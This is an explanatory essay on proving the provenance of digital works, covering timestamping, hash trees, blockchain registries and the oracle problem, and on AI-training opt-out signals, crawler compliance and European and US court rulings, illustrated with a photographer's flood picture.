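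In August 2025, the US federal judiciary published for comment a proposed Rule 707, which would apply the reliability standard for expert testimony to some machine-generated evidence offered without an expert. The rule isn't in force, but it could cover a watermark detector's score. The committee that drafts evidence rules also considered one for suspected deepfakes but held it back. Under that draft, a party who called Ana's picture a deepfake would first have to produce evidence of fabrication. Ana would then have to show that the picture was more likely than not authentic. This would discourage lawyers from dismissing real pictures as fake without evidence.

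Under the European Union's eIDAS regulation, which covers electronic identification and trust services, courts presume that a "qualified" timestamp shows the correct date and time and that the data it is attached to hasn't changed. They also presume that data with a qualified electronic seal, roughly an organisation's version of a signature, is unaltered and that its stated origin is correct. Only providers that have passed an official assessment can issue these.

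A court can't reject an ordinary electronic timestamp merely because it is electronic or unqualified, but the presumption doesn't apply to it. C2PA's list of time-stamping authorities is separate from the EU's lists of qualified providers, so a timestamp that passes C2PA's checks may not get the presumption either. If Ana wants the presumption for her flood picture, she has to choose a qualified provider. The other side could still try to rebut it, and it would cover only when the file existed and whether it has changed since.

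## What does a public ledger add?

A time-stamping authority can put a false date on a record, and its signature on that date will be genuine. EU law deals with this risk by assessing providers in advance, while a public ledger makes a false date easier to catch. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) set out to design timestamps that would stay correct even if the service colluded with a customer. One of their solutions was to make each timestamp depend on the ones before it, an idea blockchains still use.

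### Linking each record to the last

Customers send the service hashes of their files, one after another. The nth customer gets back a signed certificate containing the sequence number n, the time tₙ, the customer's number idₙ, the hash yₙ and some linking information:

Lₙ = (tₙ₋₁, idₙ₋₁, yₙ₋₁, H(Lₙ₋₁))

Lₙ, the linking information for the nth request, contains the details of the previous request and a hash of that request's linking information, which in turn covers the request before that, and so on back to the start. After processing the next request, the service tells the nth customer who made it.

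Suppose Ana's flood picture is number 500 and somebody doubts its date. The doubter can ask customer 501 for their certificate, which has to contain Ana's hash, then ask customer 502, and continue for as long as they like. To backdate a new picture, the service would have to get the picture's hash into certificates that other customers already hold. It can't post-date a picture either, because a certificate dated next week would have to include details of requests that nobody has made yet.

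Haber and Stornetta acknowledged that the service could still invent a fake chain longer than even the most suspicious challenger would check. Publishing the latest hash where many people keep copies, such as in a newspaper held by libraries, makes this much harder because a forger would have to change every copy. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020), the company Surety has used this method since 1995, and its current hash was still appearing in The New York Times in 2018.

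Haber and Stornetta also proposed a version with no central service. The document's hash selects k other customers, in effect at random, and each must sign the date. If half the customers were corrupt and k was 50, a forger would have to try about 2⁵⁰ hashes, roughly a quadrillion, to find one that selected only accomplices.

### A tree of four records

Checking a long chain one link at a time is slow. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, replaced the chain with a tree. With four records, r1 to r4, the service computes:

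```
h1 = H(r1)    h2 = H(r2)    h3 = H(r3)    h4 = H(r4)
h12 = H(h1, h2)             h34 = H(h3, h4)
root = H(h12, h34)
```

The service publishes only the root. If Ana's picture is r3, she keeps her picture and two hashes, h4 and h12. To prove that the tree includes her picture, she gives all three to the newspaper, which does the following:

1. It hashes the picture to get h3.
2. It hashes h3 with h4 to get h34.
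3. It hashes h12 with h34 and compares the result with the published root.

Ana doesn't need to show anyone the other three records, or even know what they are.

Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to the proof, so with N records the proof needs about log₂ N hashes. That is ten hashes for a thousand records and thirty for a billion. With SHA-256, thirty hashes take up 960 bytes, far less than a thumbnail image.

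The same arithmetic also reveals deletions. Suppose four more records arrive and the service combines them into h5678. The new root should be H(old root, h5678), so anyone who saved the old root can check that the new tree still contains everything in the old one. The service could still delete r2 and rebuild the tree, but the check would then fail.

Proving that a record is missing is harder. Two hashes are enough to prove that Ana's picture is in the tree, but there is no similarly short proof that it isn't unless the designers sort the entries or add a structure for this purpose.

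### Who keeps the ledger

A blockchain has no single operator. Many computers, called nodes, keep copies of the ledger, group new entries into linked blocks and follow a shared rule for choosing the next block. In Bitcoin, nodes compete to solve a puzzle that takes a lot of computation. In Ethereum, the software picks from nodes that have put up money. Rewriting Bitcoin's history would normally take a majority of the network's computing power.

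A transparency log uses hash trees too, but a named operator runs it and outsiders audit it. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, in which certificate authorities submit website certificates to public logs. A bank can watch the logs for a certificate in its name that it never requested. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, extend the idea to signed statements about software and potentially other goods. The Internet Engineering Task Force published their design, known as SCITT, as a proposed standard in June 2026. The log must include the operator's rules for accepting entries, and the operator issues a signed receipt for each accepted entry that people can check offline.

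| | Public blockchain | Transparency log |
|---|---|---|
| Who can add an entry | Usually anyone who pays the fee | Anyone who meets the operator's published rules |
| Who decides the order | The network, by a shared rule | The operator |
| The main way to cheat | Gain control of enough of the network | Show different readers different versions |
| How people notice | Nodes compare their copies | Readers and auditors compare roots |
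| Who answers for a mistake | Often nobody in particular | The operator |

A news agency that only wants to show when it filed its pictures probably doesn't need a blockchain. Publishing the root hash of a log in a few newspapers gives the same evidence of the order of entries and of any deletions, without a cryptocurrency.

Certificate Transparency works well partly because the victim can recognise a false entry. The bank knows which certificates it requested, and each entry contains a domain name it can search for. Ana also knows which pictures she registered, but a stranger's entry for a cropped copy of her picture contains the hash of a file she has never seen.

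### The stranger registers first

Before accepting an entry, a blockchain's nodes typically check its format, its signature and whether the sender has paid the fee. Suppose someone submits an entry claiming that the owner of a particular key took the picture with a particular hash. These checks can't test whether the claim is true, and neither can a validator's checks on a manifest. Adding nodes doesn't help, because they all run the same checks on the same entry and none has independent evidence of who took the picture.

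A ledger can get its readers to agree on what people submitted and in what order, but they have to take someone's word for any outside fact. Writers on blockchains call this the oracle problem, after the term for any person, sensor or service that supplies outside facts to a ledger. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (2019), from NIST, warns that there may be no way to determine whether recorded input reflects real events, and notes that other digital systems have the same difficulty. *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?* (2025) points out that a blockchain can't verify that a document is authentic or that the person uploading it has the legal right to do so.

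*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) explains that a blockchain's nodes can't each look up an outside fact, because they have to repeat one another's calculations and get identical results, and a website might answer differently a minute later. An oracle therefore fetches the fact once and records it, and the nodes agree on that record. *SoK* (2019), a survey of blockchain uses, adds that a later auditor can't confirm what the outside source answered at the time.

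Suppose Ana publishes her flood picture on Sunday without registering it. On Monday the stranger registers a copy as their own work. On Thursday Ana finds out and registers hers. The ledger correctly proves that the stranger registered first. Nobody has tampered with it or stolen a key, but a reader who credits the earliest entry will credit the wrong person.

Ana could have prevented this by registering the hash before she published, while nobody else had the file. Once a picture is public, an entry shows only that someone had a copy, and a program could register every new picture on a website within seconds. Haber and Stornetta suggested that businesses routinely timestamp all their documents, before anyone knows which ones will matter. A newsroom would need only one timestamp a day, over a list of hashes.

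In June 2018, Terence Eden registered a claim to have painted the Mona Lisa with Verisart, a company that certified artworks on the Bitcoin blockchain. *How I became Leonardo da Vinci on the Blockchain* (Eden, 2018) describes the process: Verisart asked for an email address and a photograph, and Eden took the photograph from Wikipedia. A defender of the service, whom Bitcoinist quotes, replied that Verisart collects and timestamps evidence but isn't an authority, and that the claim was obviously fraudulent. That is a fair description of what a timestamp does, but the fraud was obvious only because everyone knows who painted the Mona Lisa. A false claim to the photograph of Ana's street would be harder to spot, because hardly anyone knows who took it.

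### Five ways to check the claim

*Formalizing Oracle Trust Models for blockchain-based business applications* (2022) argues that a system with an oracle needs a "trust model", an explanation of why anyone should believe the oracle. Designers have proposed at least five ways to make entries more believable, and each requires readers to trust someone different.

A registry can require a deposit that registrants lose if their claim proves false. Suppose a false registration would earn the stranger $50 if nobody exposed it, and nothing otherwise. If q is the chance of exposure and D is the deposit, cheating is profitable on average when (1 − q) × 50 is greater than q × D. A $200 deposit removes the profit if the chance of exposure is 20%, but at 1% the deposit has to be $4,950. Ana would have to put up the same amount for each of her own pictures. The deposit isn't evidence of who took the photograph,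 so readers have to trust that somebody is checking and that whoever rules on the claim will get it right.

**Voting.** A registry can let holders of its currency vote on a disputed claim and penalize those who end up in the minority. This can work for a football score, which every voter can look up, but voters on Ana's case would have little to go on except the two entries. Adding voters helps only when most of them have good evidence. If the stranger's earlier date misled them, so that each had only a 40% chance of choosing Ana, a majority of five independent voters would choose her 32% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 2% of the time. With a 60% chance each, the figures would be 68% and 98%.

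If votes depend on how much currency people hold, a rich holder also has more influence. In March 2025, Polymarket, a prediction market that settles disputes this way, paid out on a bet that Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the US before April, although the two countries hadn't signed one. Users blamed a large token holder. The prediction-market study reports that attackers took more than $400 million from automated financial services in 2022 by manipulating oracles in 41 attacks. It favours combining automated decisions with human oversight.

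**Trusted attesters.** A news agency could check that Ana took the picture and sign a statement saying so. This is probably the most useful answer, but readers must then trust the agency, and they could have trusted its signature without a ledger. The ledger adds a date and prevents the agency from withdrawing the statement unnoticed. *Farewell to Westphalia* (2025) asks what a perfectly decentralised blockchain would achieve if all its outside information came from one source. *Blockchain Oracle Design Patterns* (2021) describes pools of oracles, which reduce this dependence only if their members check separately instead of, for example, all relying on the same caption.

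If Ana's camera signed the picture, her claim is much stronger than that of a stranger who has only a copy. But readers have to trust the manufacturer and the device, and the stranger could still get a signature by exploiting a flaw like Nikon's or by photographing Ana's picture on a screen. A camera also can't determine who owns the rights to what it records.

A registry can accept every claim and let others dispute it. This takes little work because most claims go unchallenged, but it relies on the victim to notice a false claim. Ana would have to know that the registry exists, find an entry for a file with a different hash, and object before any deadline. If software has already sent licence fees to the stranger, she also needs a way to recover them. Readers have to trust the arbitrator, and they can't assume that anyone has checked an unchallenged entry.

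SCITT allows several parties to register conflicting statements about the same item and leaves readers to choose whom to believe. Birkholz and colleagues write that registering a statement "only proves it was produced by an Issuer", and that issuers can leave out statements they would rather not publish. The main benefit is accountability, because a company that signs a false statement can't later deny making it.

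### What people have registered

The largest experiment in putting pictures on ledgers was the market for non-fungible tokens (NFTs), unique blockchain entries that sellers can offer as representing a picture or another item. In January 2022, OpenSea, a leading marketplace, limited the number of items that people could create with its free tool, then reversed the decision after complaints. Vice's *More Than 80% of NFTs Created for Free on OpenSea Are Fraud* quotes OpenSea's explanation that over 80% of the items made with the tool were "plagiarized works, fake collections, and spam". PetaPixel's *Over 80% of NFTs Minted for Free on OpenSea Were Fake* (2022) reports that the limit was 50 items.

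That figure covers one free tool, not all NFTs, and it includes spam, which needn't involve a false claim of authorship. OpenSea was also defending an unpopular decision, but it had little reason to exaggerate fraud on its own site. The figure suggests what happens when registration is free and nobody checks, though a fee alone wouldn't have stopped someone who expected to sell a stolen picture for more than the fee.

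At the request of two US senators, the Copyright Office and the Patent and Trademark Office studied NFTs and published their report in March 2024 (U.S. Copyright Office, 2024). They acknowledged that NFTs might help artists earn money from resales and manage licences, but also recognised concerns that buyers and sellers don't know which rights a sale involves and that NFTs can make infringement easier. They concluded that existing law could deal with infringement and advised against changing their own registration practices to accommodate NFTs.

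People easily mistake a token for proof, as the Patent and Trademark Office's own wording shows. USPTO and U.S. Copyright Office's *Non-Fungible Tokens and Intellectual Property* (2024) records a complaint that the trademark office requires applicants to describe goods as "authenticated by" NFTs, although an NFT doesn't always authenticate anything. Another participant noted that the image a buyer thinks they are buying is often hosted on a separate website.

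Newer registries record more detail. Numbers Protocol registers photographs and videos, and its developers proposed an Ethereum standard, ERC-7053, in 2023. Each entry under the standard records the account that made it, an identifier computed from the file and any other data the account holder supplies. Anyone with the file can check the identifier, but the standard provides no way to check whether the other data is true.

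Story, a blockchain that opened in February 2025, lets people register works and attach licence terms that software can apply. Under its launch design, people can object to a registration only after it has been made. A challenger puts up a bond and can allege, for example, that the registered work is somebody else's. If the registrant contests this, the case can go to a vote of token holders under the same system that Polymarket used. A company that takes a licence through Story can verify which account granted it, but whether the account's owner had the right to do so may remain untested unless someone objects.

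### When an entry should disappear

Ledger entries are permanent, as Eden's claim to the Mona Lisa is, so the stranger's entry will remain even if the vote favors Ana. The correction will be a later entry. Anyone who reads the whole history will see both, but software that stops at the first match will still credit the stranger.

Permanence is also a legal problem under European data protection law, which gives people the right to have their personal data corrected and, in many cases, erased. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, adopted the final version of its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* on 7 July 2026. The guidelines accept that a later entry can sometimes satisfy the right to correction. The EDPB concedes that erasing data from a blockchain may be impracticable, but says that organisations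 can't use technical impossibility as an excuse. They have to plan for erasure before they write any data to a blockchain, and if they haven't, complying may mean deleting the whole blockchain.

A woman in Ana's photograph might agree to have her name in the registry and later change her mind. If her consent was the legal basis for storing the name, the EDPB says the organisation responsible must delete it or make it anonymous. Adding "consent withdrawn" next to her name would leave the name in place. Her consent to storing her name is separate from permission to train an AI model on the picture.

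On a public blockchain, she may not even know whom to ask. The EDPB therefore tells organisations to favour permissioned blockchains, where an authority decides who can take part and responsibilities are easier to assign. Its guidelines allow public blockchains when public access is necessary for the purpose, although some commenters claimed that the draft banned them, according to the EDPB's consultation report (2026).

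Storing hashes instead of names doesn't remove the problem, because the EDPB treats a hash of personal data as personal data, even when the organisation mixes in a secret value. With a plain hash, anyone who guesses the name can hash it and compare. Mixing in a long random secret prevents this, and deleting the secret and the original should then break the link between the hash and the person, as long as nobody kept a copy and the hash function remains secure.

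A perfectly hiding commitment offers stronger protection. In Pedersen's scheme, the ledger stores C = gᵐ × hʳ, where m is a number representing the data, r is a random secret, and g and h are fixed public values. For any other m′ there is some r′ that gives the same C. Once the organisation has deleted m and r, C is equally consistent with every possible name, so even unlimited computing power couldn't recover the right one. However, someone who could compute the r′ for a different m′ could claim to have registered something else, which is infeasible today but would be possible with a large quantum computer.

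These methods protect people by making an entry useless to anyone without the secret, which is a problem for a registry of works. Ana wants a newspaper or an AI company that finds her picture to be able to look it up without asking her. A plain hash of the file or a public fingerprint allows that, but either one also lets anyone with the picture find her entry for as long as the ledger exists. If she is photographing somewhere dangerous, the entry could help the authorities trace the picture to her long after she has taken it down.

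## Can a record show that someone consented to AI training?

Suppose Ana accepts the loss of privacy and registers a public fingerprint of her flood picture, so that any AI company with a copy can look it up. Her entry includes the words "no AI training". The company looks up another photographer's picture and finds an entry that allows training. The company can check that nobody has altered either entry, but it also needs to know whether the people who made those decisions had the right to.

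### What a record of consent would have to establish

A complete record would settle seven points, and a signature helps with some much more than others.

| What the record should establish | In Ana's case | What a signature can support |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Ana ticked the box, not a colleague or a stranger | Whoever controls a certain credential made the statement |
| That this person holds the rights | No agency, employer or co-author has a say | Nothing, because the answer is in contracts |
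| Which work | This picture, including crops and copies | The exact file, while near-copies need a watermark or fingerprint |
| Which use | Training an image generator, or only building a search index | The wording, but not what each side took it to mean |
| When | Before the company copied the picture | The date, if there's a trusted timestamp |
| Whether the choice was informed | Ana knew about the box and what ticking it would do | At most, the text that the software showed her |
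| Whether the decision still stands | Ana hasn't changed her mind | Nothing after the date of signing |

The signature on a permission stays valid after the signer changes her mind. A company would therefore need a current list of withdrawals and would have to check it before each training run, much as a validator checks whether an issuer has revoked a certificate. This would only keep the signer's picture out of future models, because nobody can reliably remove one picture's influence from a finished model without retraining it.

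How much an informed choice matters depends on the area of law. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, consent to the use of personal data has to be specific, informed and unambiguous. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2019, in a case about the lottery company Planet49, that a pre-ticked box isn't consent. These rules would protect the woman whose face appears in Ana's picture if a company relied on her consent. Under copyright law, a photographer who accepts a contract without reading it has usually still granted the licence. A company can therefore have good proof of a licence without any proof that the photographer made an informed choice.

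### A licence, an opt-out and silence

A licence gives permission to use a work on stated terms, while an opt-out signal is a machine-readable refusal. Most websites have neither. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, found opt-outs on about 1.3% of reachable sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany (45,837 of 3,445,751).

In the EU, a company can often train AI on a work if the rightsholder has said nothing. The 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of digital material, unless the rightsholder has expressly reserved that use. A company that trains on an unmarked picture is therefore relying on a legal exception, not on consent. If a photographer put her pictures online in 2009 and died in 2015, before anyone had heard of AI opt-out signals, the law may allow training on them,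 but her silence isn't evidence of what she wanted.

A licence is also valid only if the person who granted it had the right to do so. If the company relied on the stranger's signed permission for Ana's picture, it would probably still infringe her copyright, because infringement generally doesn't depend on intent. If the company could find the stranger, it could try to recover its losses from him.

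### Where each signal is kept

*TDM·AI*, a proposal for attaching opt-outs to individual works, distinguishes between signals placed at a web location, in the file itself, and in an external record linked to a fingerprint of the content.

**robots.txt** is a text file at the top level of a website. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, standardised it in 2022. To keep out OpenAI's training crawler and the crawler of Common Crawl, a non-profit whose web archive many AI developers use, a site owner would write:

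```
User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /
```

The owner has to name each crawler, so a new one can crawl the site until it is added to the list. The rules also control only which pages a crawler fetches, not what its operator does with them. In September 2025, Cloudflare, a company that handles web traffic for many sites, tried to address this second limitation with Content Signals, an extra line such as `Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no`.

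**TDMRep**, the TDM Reservation Protocol, comes from a community group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) but isn't an official W3C standard. Its basic signal is `tdm-reservation: 1`, which site owners can put in a file on the site, in the server's response or in a page's code. Publishers can add a link to licence terms. Versions from 2024 also cover EPUB and PDF files, according to W3C slides (2025). Because modern search engines also mine text, a full reservation could appear to forbid search. Members of the W3C group suggest using robots.txt to allow search, but the specification doesn't explain how robots.txt and TDMRep should be used together.

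AIPREF, an IETF working group, is trying to agree on a standard vocabulary for preferences about how AI systems use content, and on ways of attaching those preferences to the content. *Divergent Mechanisms, Elusive Vocabularies* (Keller, 2026), whose author edits the vocabulary draft, describes how the group missed its August 2025 target. Publishers wanted to refuse AI summaries while staying in search results. Search engine companies answered that search now depends too heavily on AI to separate the two. By the end of 2025 the draft had only two categories, foundation-model training and search, and the group hadn't agreed on either.

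**Really Simple Licensing (RSL)** lets a site set terms for AI training instead of only refusing it. The site's robots.txt file links to a machine-readable licence, which can set a price for training or other uses. Version 1.0 came out in late 2025 with support from publishers and content delivery networks, companies that deliver web pages on a site's behalf. A crawler operator that pays a social network under such a scheme gets the network's permission, but whether that covers Ana's picture depends on the terms that she, or whoever reposted it, accepted.

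A signer can use the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG) assertion in a C2PA manifest to mark a file as "allowed", "notAllowed" or "constrained" separately for data mining, AI training in general, generative AI training and use as input to a finished model. An older image-metadata property from IPTC and PLUS, a picture-licensing standards group, expresses similar choices without a signature.

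**Registries** store the refusal outside the file. The best-known one for AI training, Spawning's Do Not Train registry, closed when the company apparently stopped operating in summer 2025. Spawning's support for ai.txt, a separate opt-out file, ended at the same time. A photographer who had relied on the registry would have had to record the refusal again elsewhere.

Valid opt-outs can have legal force in the EU, so the last column of this table covers only practical enforcement.

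| Signal | Attaches to | Survives copying? | Who can set it | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt and Content Signals | A site or part of one | No | Whoever controls the site | The crawler's cooperation, unless the site adds a firewall |
| TDMRep | A web address, or an EPUB or PDF file | Only inside those files | The site operator or publisher | The crawler's cooperation |
| AIPREF | A site or web address | No | The site operator | Nothing yet, because the standard is unfinished |
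| RSL | A site or web address | Not usually | The site operator | Supporting networks can turn away crawlers without a licence |
| IPTC/PLUS property | An image or video file | Until software strips the metadata | Anyone who can edit the file | The developer's cooperation |
| CAWG assertion | A signed file | Until software strips the manifest | Whoever gets it into a signed manifest | The developer's cooperation |
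| Registry | The work, through a fingerprint | Yes, if the fingerprint still matches | Whoever registers first, unless somebody checks | The developer's willingness to search it |

Ana can edit the robots.txt file on her own website but not the one on the social network where the cropped copy ended up. Keller points out that the people who control websites often don't own the rights to what is on them. A network can therefore block or admit a crawler against the wishes of the people who made the pictures.

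Fingerprint registries deal best with copying, and the European Commission has paid for a study of one. Pinsent Masons' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study* describes a system based on ISCC, the open fingerprint standard. The study proposes testing a central search tool connected to industry or national registries (Preiss, 2026, *EU study backs copyright registry pilot for AI training opt-outs*). The registry wouldn't determine who owns a work, so the stranger could register Ana's picture too.

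False registrations would do less harm here than in a registry that pays creators. If the stranger falsely forbids training on Ana's picture, the company loses one picture out of millions. The same applies when two different pictures have matching fingerprints. But a false permission could put Ana's work into a model against her wishes. A registry that accepts only refusals therefore needs much less checking than one that also grants licences.

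### Who sets the opt-out?

An opt-out doesn't always reflect a choice by the site's owner. In October 2026, Lawenda compared the signals on those 3.4 million sites with the standard files that website platforms generate. These defaults accounted for 78% of opt-outs in the Czech Republic, 71% in Slovakia, and between 15% and 20% in the other three countries.

| Platform or service | Setting | Share of its sites with the opt-out |
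|---|---|---|
| IdoSell, Polish online shops | On unless the merchant changes it | 95.2% |
| Shoptet, Czech online shops | On unless the merchant changes it | 60.3% |
| Cloudflare's managed robots.txt | Off unless the customer turns it on | 0.32% to 2.09%, depending on the country |
| Squarespace | Off unless the owner turns it on | 0.19% |

Shoptet's signal also shows how quickly one company can change what thousands of others appear to want. Lawenda sampled 25 shops in Common Crawl's archive and found that the line had appeared on 23 of them between mid-August and mid-September 2026, which is consistent with a single update. Without that template, the Czech opt-out rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84%. Shopkeepers can change the setting, and some may have looked at it and agreed, but their signal is the same as that of shopkeepers who have never opened the menu.

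Estimates of how many sites opt out also depend on where researchers look. Common Crawl's crawler obeys robots.txt, so sites that block it rarely appear in lists built from its archive. Lawenda drew a random sample from the Slovak domain registry and found that 4.78% of sites missing from the Common Crawl list opted out, compared with 2.94% of sites on it. Popular sites opt out far more often than ordinary ones. Of the 131 German sites in the global top 10,000, 31.3% opted out. These counts still miss sites that block crawlers with a firewall, because that leaves no trace in files such as robots.txt.

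*Consent in Crisis* (2024), by the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit AI training data, examined 14,000 web domains behind three widely used training datasets. In one year, robots.txt restrictions grew to cover about 5% of the text in one of the datasets, C4, and at least 28% of the text from C4's most important actively maintained sources. Websites' terms of service restricted crawling of 45% of C4. A site's terms and its robots.txt file often disagreed, and when they do, a developer has no technical way to know which one the owner meant.

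Lawenda found far fewer opt-outs in terms of service, on at most 0.1% of sites. The two results are compatible because C4's largest sources are very different from an average Slovak shop's website, and because the 2024 audit counted restrictions on crawling in general, while Lawenda looked for refusals of data mining or AI training.

### Do crawlers obey?

According to a workshop report from the Internet Architecture Board, AI crawlers differ considerably in how they treat robots.txt because nobody has coordinated its use for AI. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) cites one study that found moderate compliance among AI bots and another that found that the major AI crawlers generally obey robots.txt. The first study traced some of the disobedience to spoofing, in which one crawler uses another's name.

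*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) tested whether bots obey robots.txt by varying the instructions on an institution's websites and tracking 130 self-declared bots in the access logs over 40 days. Bots complied less often when the instructions were stricter, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file at all. The results cover only one institution's websites and bots that identified themselves, so they don't measure how often anonymous scrapers ignore the rules.

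A crawler's name is easy to spoof because it is just text that its operator writes. An IETF working group has been designing a way for crawlers to sign their requests, which could let a website tell the real GPTBot from an impostor. The website still couldn't force an unsigned scraper to identify itself, so it would have to decide whether to turn away every visitor without a signature. IPTC's *Generative AI Opt-Out Best Practices* (2025) advises publishers to block AI crawlers with firewalls as well as declare their preferences.

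Ana wouldn't be fully protected even if every crawler obeyed robots.txt. A crawler could respect the file on her site and still take the cropped copy from the social network. A developer could also use an archive collected before she added the notice. In both cases, the developer could truthfully say that its crawlers follow robots.txt.

### Licences that go missing upstream

Developers often get training data from other people's collections, which may combine earlier ones. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative traced the licences of more than 1,800 text datasets. Popular hosting sites omitted the licence for more than 70% of datasets, and error rates were above 50%. The researchers cut the share without a known licence to around 30% by checking the original sources. The correct licence was often more restrictive than the one listed on the hosting site.

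Small error rates add up over a chain of copies. If each of five handovers had an independent 90% chance of passing on the licence correctly, the final developer would receive the correct one only 59% of the time. Signing each handover would show who introduced a mistake, but it wouldn't correct it, and it wouldn't help if the first person had taken the work without asking.

Adobe Firefly's consent chain looked sound at the last step. When Adobe launched the image generator in 2023, it said it had trained the model on licensed images from its Adobe Stock library, openly licensed work and out-of-copyright material. In April 2024, Bloomberg reported that about 5% of the training images were AI-generated, including some from Midjourney, a rival generator. Midjourney's founder, David Holz, had told Forbes in 2022 that the company hadn't sought consent from living artists or copyright holders.

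The people who uploaded those pictures to Adobe Stock could accept its licence terms, but they couldn't consent on behalf of the artists whose work had trained Midjourney. Adobe Stock already required contributors to label AI-generated images, and Adobe replied to the report that it moderates every submission, but the label doesn't identify the artists whose work the generator learned from. The 5% of training images that were AI-generated didn't necessarily infringe anyone's copyright, because an AI image can be quite unlike any particular work in the generator's training data. But Adobe's customers had reason to think that the artists whose work trained Firefly had agreed to this, and for part of the data that wasn't true.

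In 2023 some Adobe Stock photographers complained that they had accepted the library's terms before Adobe's image generator, Firefly, existed and had never expected to help train one. Adobe relied on the existing contributor agreement and later paid contributors a bonus. A record of that agreement would prove that the photographers accepted the terms, but not that they had AI training in mind.

### The LAION rulings in Hamburg

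A German court case depended on what kind of record counts as an opt-out. LAION, a non-profit, published a free dataset of 5.85 billion links to online images with text descriptions. To check that the descriptions matched the images, it downloaded them, including one by the photographer Robert Kneschke from a picture agency's website. Kneschke sued. The agency's terms forbade using "automated programs, applets, bots or the like" to access the site or its content.

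The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim in September 2024, mainly because the law has a separate exception for scientific research. It also suggested in passing that an opt-out in ordinary language might count as machine-readable. The Higher Regional Court upheld the dismissal on 10 December 2025 and also relied on the general text-and-data-mining exception, according to its press release, *KI und Urheberrecht* (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, 2025).

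Three of the appeal court's findings bear directly on records, as CMS's *Vervielfältigung eines Fotos für Erstellung eines KI-Trainingsdatensatzes zulässig*, a law firm's analysis, explains:

- **Who can opt out.** Kneschke could rely on the agency's notice although he hadn't written it, because he had agreed to sell his pictures on the agency's terms.
- **What machine-readable means.** It isn't enough for software to be able to read the words. Software also has to be able to interpret them as a refusal, so that it leaves the work out.
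- **Which date matters.** LAION downloaded the picture in the second half of 2021, and Kneschke hadn't shown that software could understand such a sentence then. The court noted that generative AI systems with that ability came out only at the end of 2022.

The same sentence on the same website might therefore be a valid opt-out against a crawler today. This is reasonable, since a language model that can summarise a contract can also recognise the words "no bots". But it makes an opt-out's validity depend on what software could do when the copying happened, which no signature on the notice can establish. Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* adds that automated systems need a shared vocabulary to act on refusals reliably.

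Germany's Federal Court of Justice scheduled a hearing for 3 September 2026 and will rule on 17 December, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). The EU's Court of Justice is also considering whether the exception covers AI training at all, in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google. In November its Advocate General, who advises the judges but doesn't bind them, said that training should mostly remain legal, according to dasTECHNO's *EuGH-Generalanwalt* (2026).

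Courts and legislatures elsewhere in Europe have set different requirements. Polish law requires an online opt-out to include metadata, while Slovak law doesn't specify any form. An Amsterdam court held that a robots.txt file excluding only certain AI crawlers was insufficient. A Budapest appeal court accepted robots.txt as a machine-readable objection in a case about a search engine. A publisher that sells in all these countries can't assume that one signal will work everywhere.

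### The European list of accepted signals

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to identify and respect opt-outs under the copyright directive. A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 commits its signatories to follow robots.txt and other protocols adopted by a standards body or generally agreed on by stakeholders at EU level. Uuk notes that signatories must also publish details of their crawlers and notify rightsholders of changes.

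The Commission wanted to turn the general agreement into a list of protocols. It consulted on seven between December 2025 and January 2026 and found strong disagreement, according to *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We?* by CEPIC, the association of European picture agencies. In its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), the Commission described the process as still under way. Lawenda found that no list had appeared by October.

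Technology companies have lobbied against adopting much beyond robots.txt. *Copyright & AI*, published on the Disruptive Competition Project, a site run by an industry association, argues that only robots.txt is mature enough. It says TDMRep adds nothing to robots.txt and can contradict it. It objects to the CAWG assertion because platforms strip metadata, a camera's signature doesn't prove copyright ownership, and attaching identities to files can endanger journalists.

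Those objections to the CAWG assertion are mostly right. But robots.txt doesn't prove ownership either, and it doesn't help Ana once somebody else reposts her picture. AI companies have an obvious reason to prefer robots.txt, since they would only have to check the site where they found a picture and could ignore whatever the photographer attached to the file. A list containing one signal for sites and another for individual works would cover more cases, but it would sometimes require choosing between contradictory signals.

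### What American courts look at instead

The United States has no equivalent rule that makes an opt-out decisive. Developers usually rely on fair use, a defence that depends on factors such as the purpose of the use and its effect on the market for the work. Whether the owner objected doesn't settle whether the use was fair.

In June 2025, two federal trial judges in California decided AI training cases on evidence other than records of consent. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge held that training on books was fair use but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies wasn't. The evidence that counted against Anthropic showed where its copies came from, not whether the authors had objected to training. The company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge ruled for Meta because the authors had produced too little evidence of harm to their market, but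 thought that training without permission would be illegal in many other cases.

Robots.txt has also had limited force in US courts. In December 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed the publisher Ziff Davis's claim that OpenAI had illegally bypassed an access control by ignoring the file. The judge compared robots.txt to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass. A firewall can block crawlers rather than just ask them to stay out, which is another reason for publishers to use one.

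### How a signal shifts the burden of proof

The best argument for opt-out signals is that they change what each side has to show. The Hamburg appeal court held that whoever relies on the exception must prove there was no valid opt-out, but the rightsholder must first show that a notice existed and what form it took, including, where necessary, that it was machine-readable.

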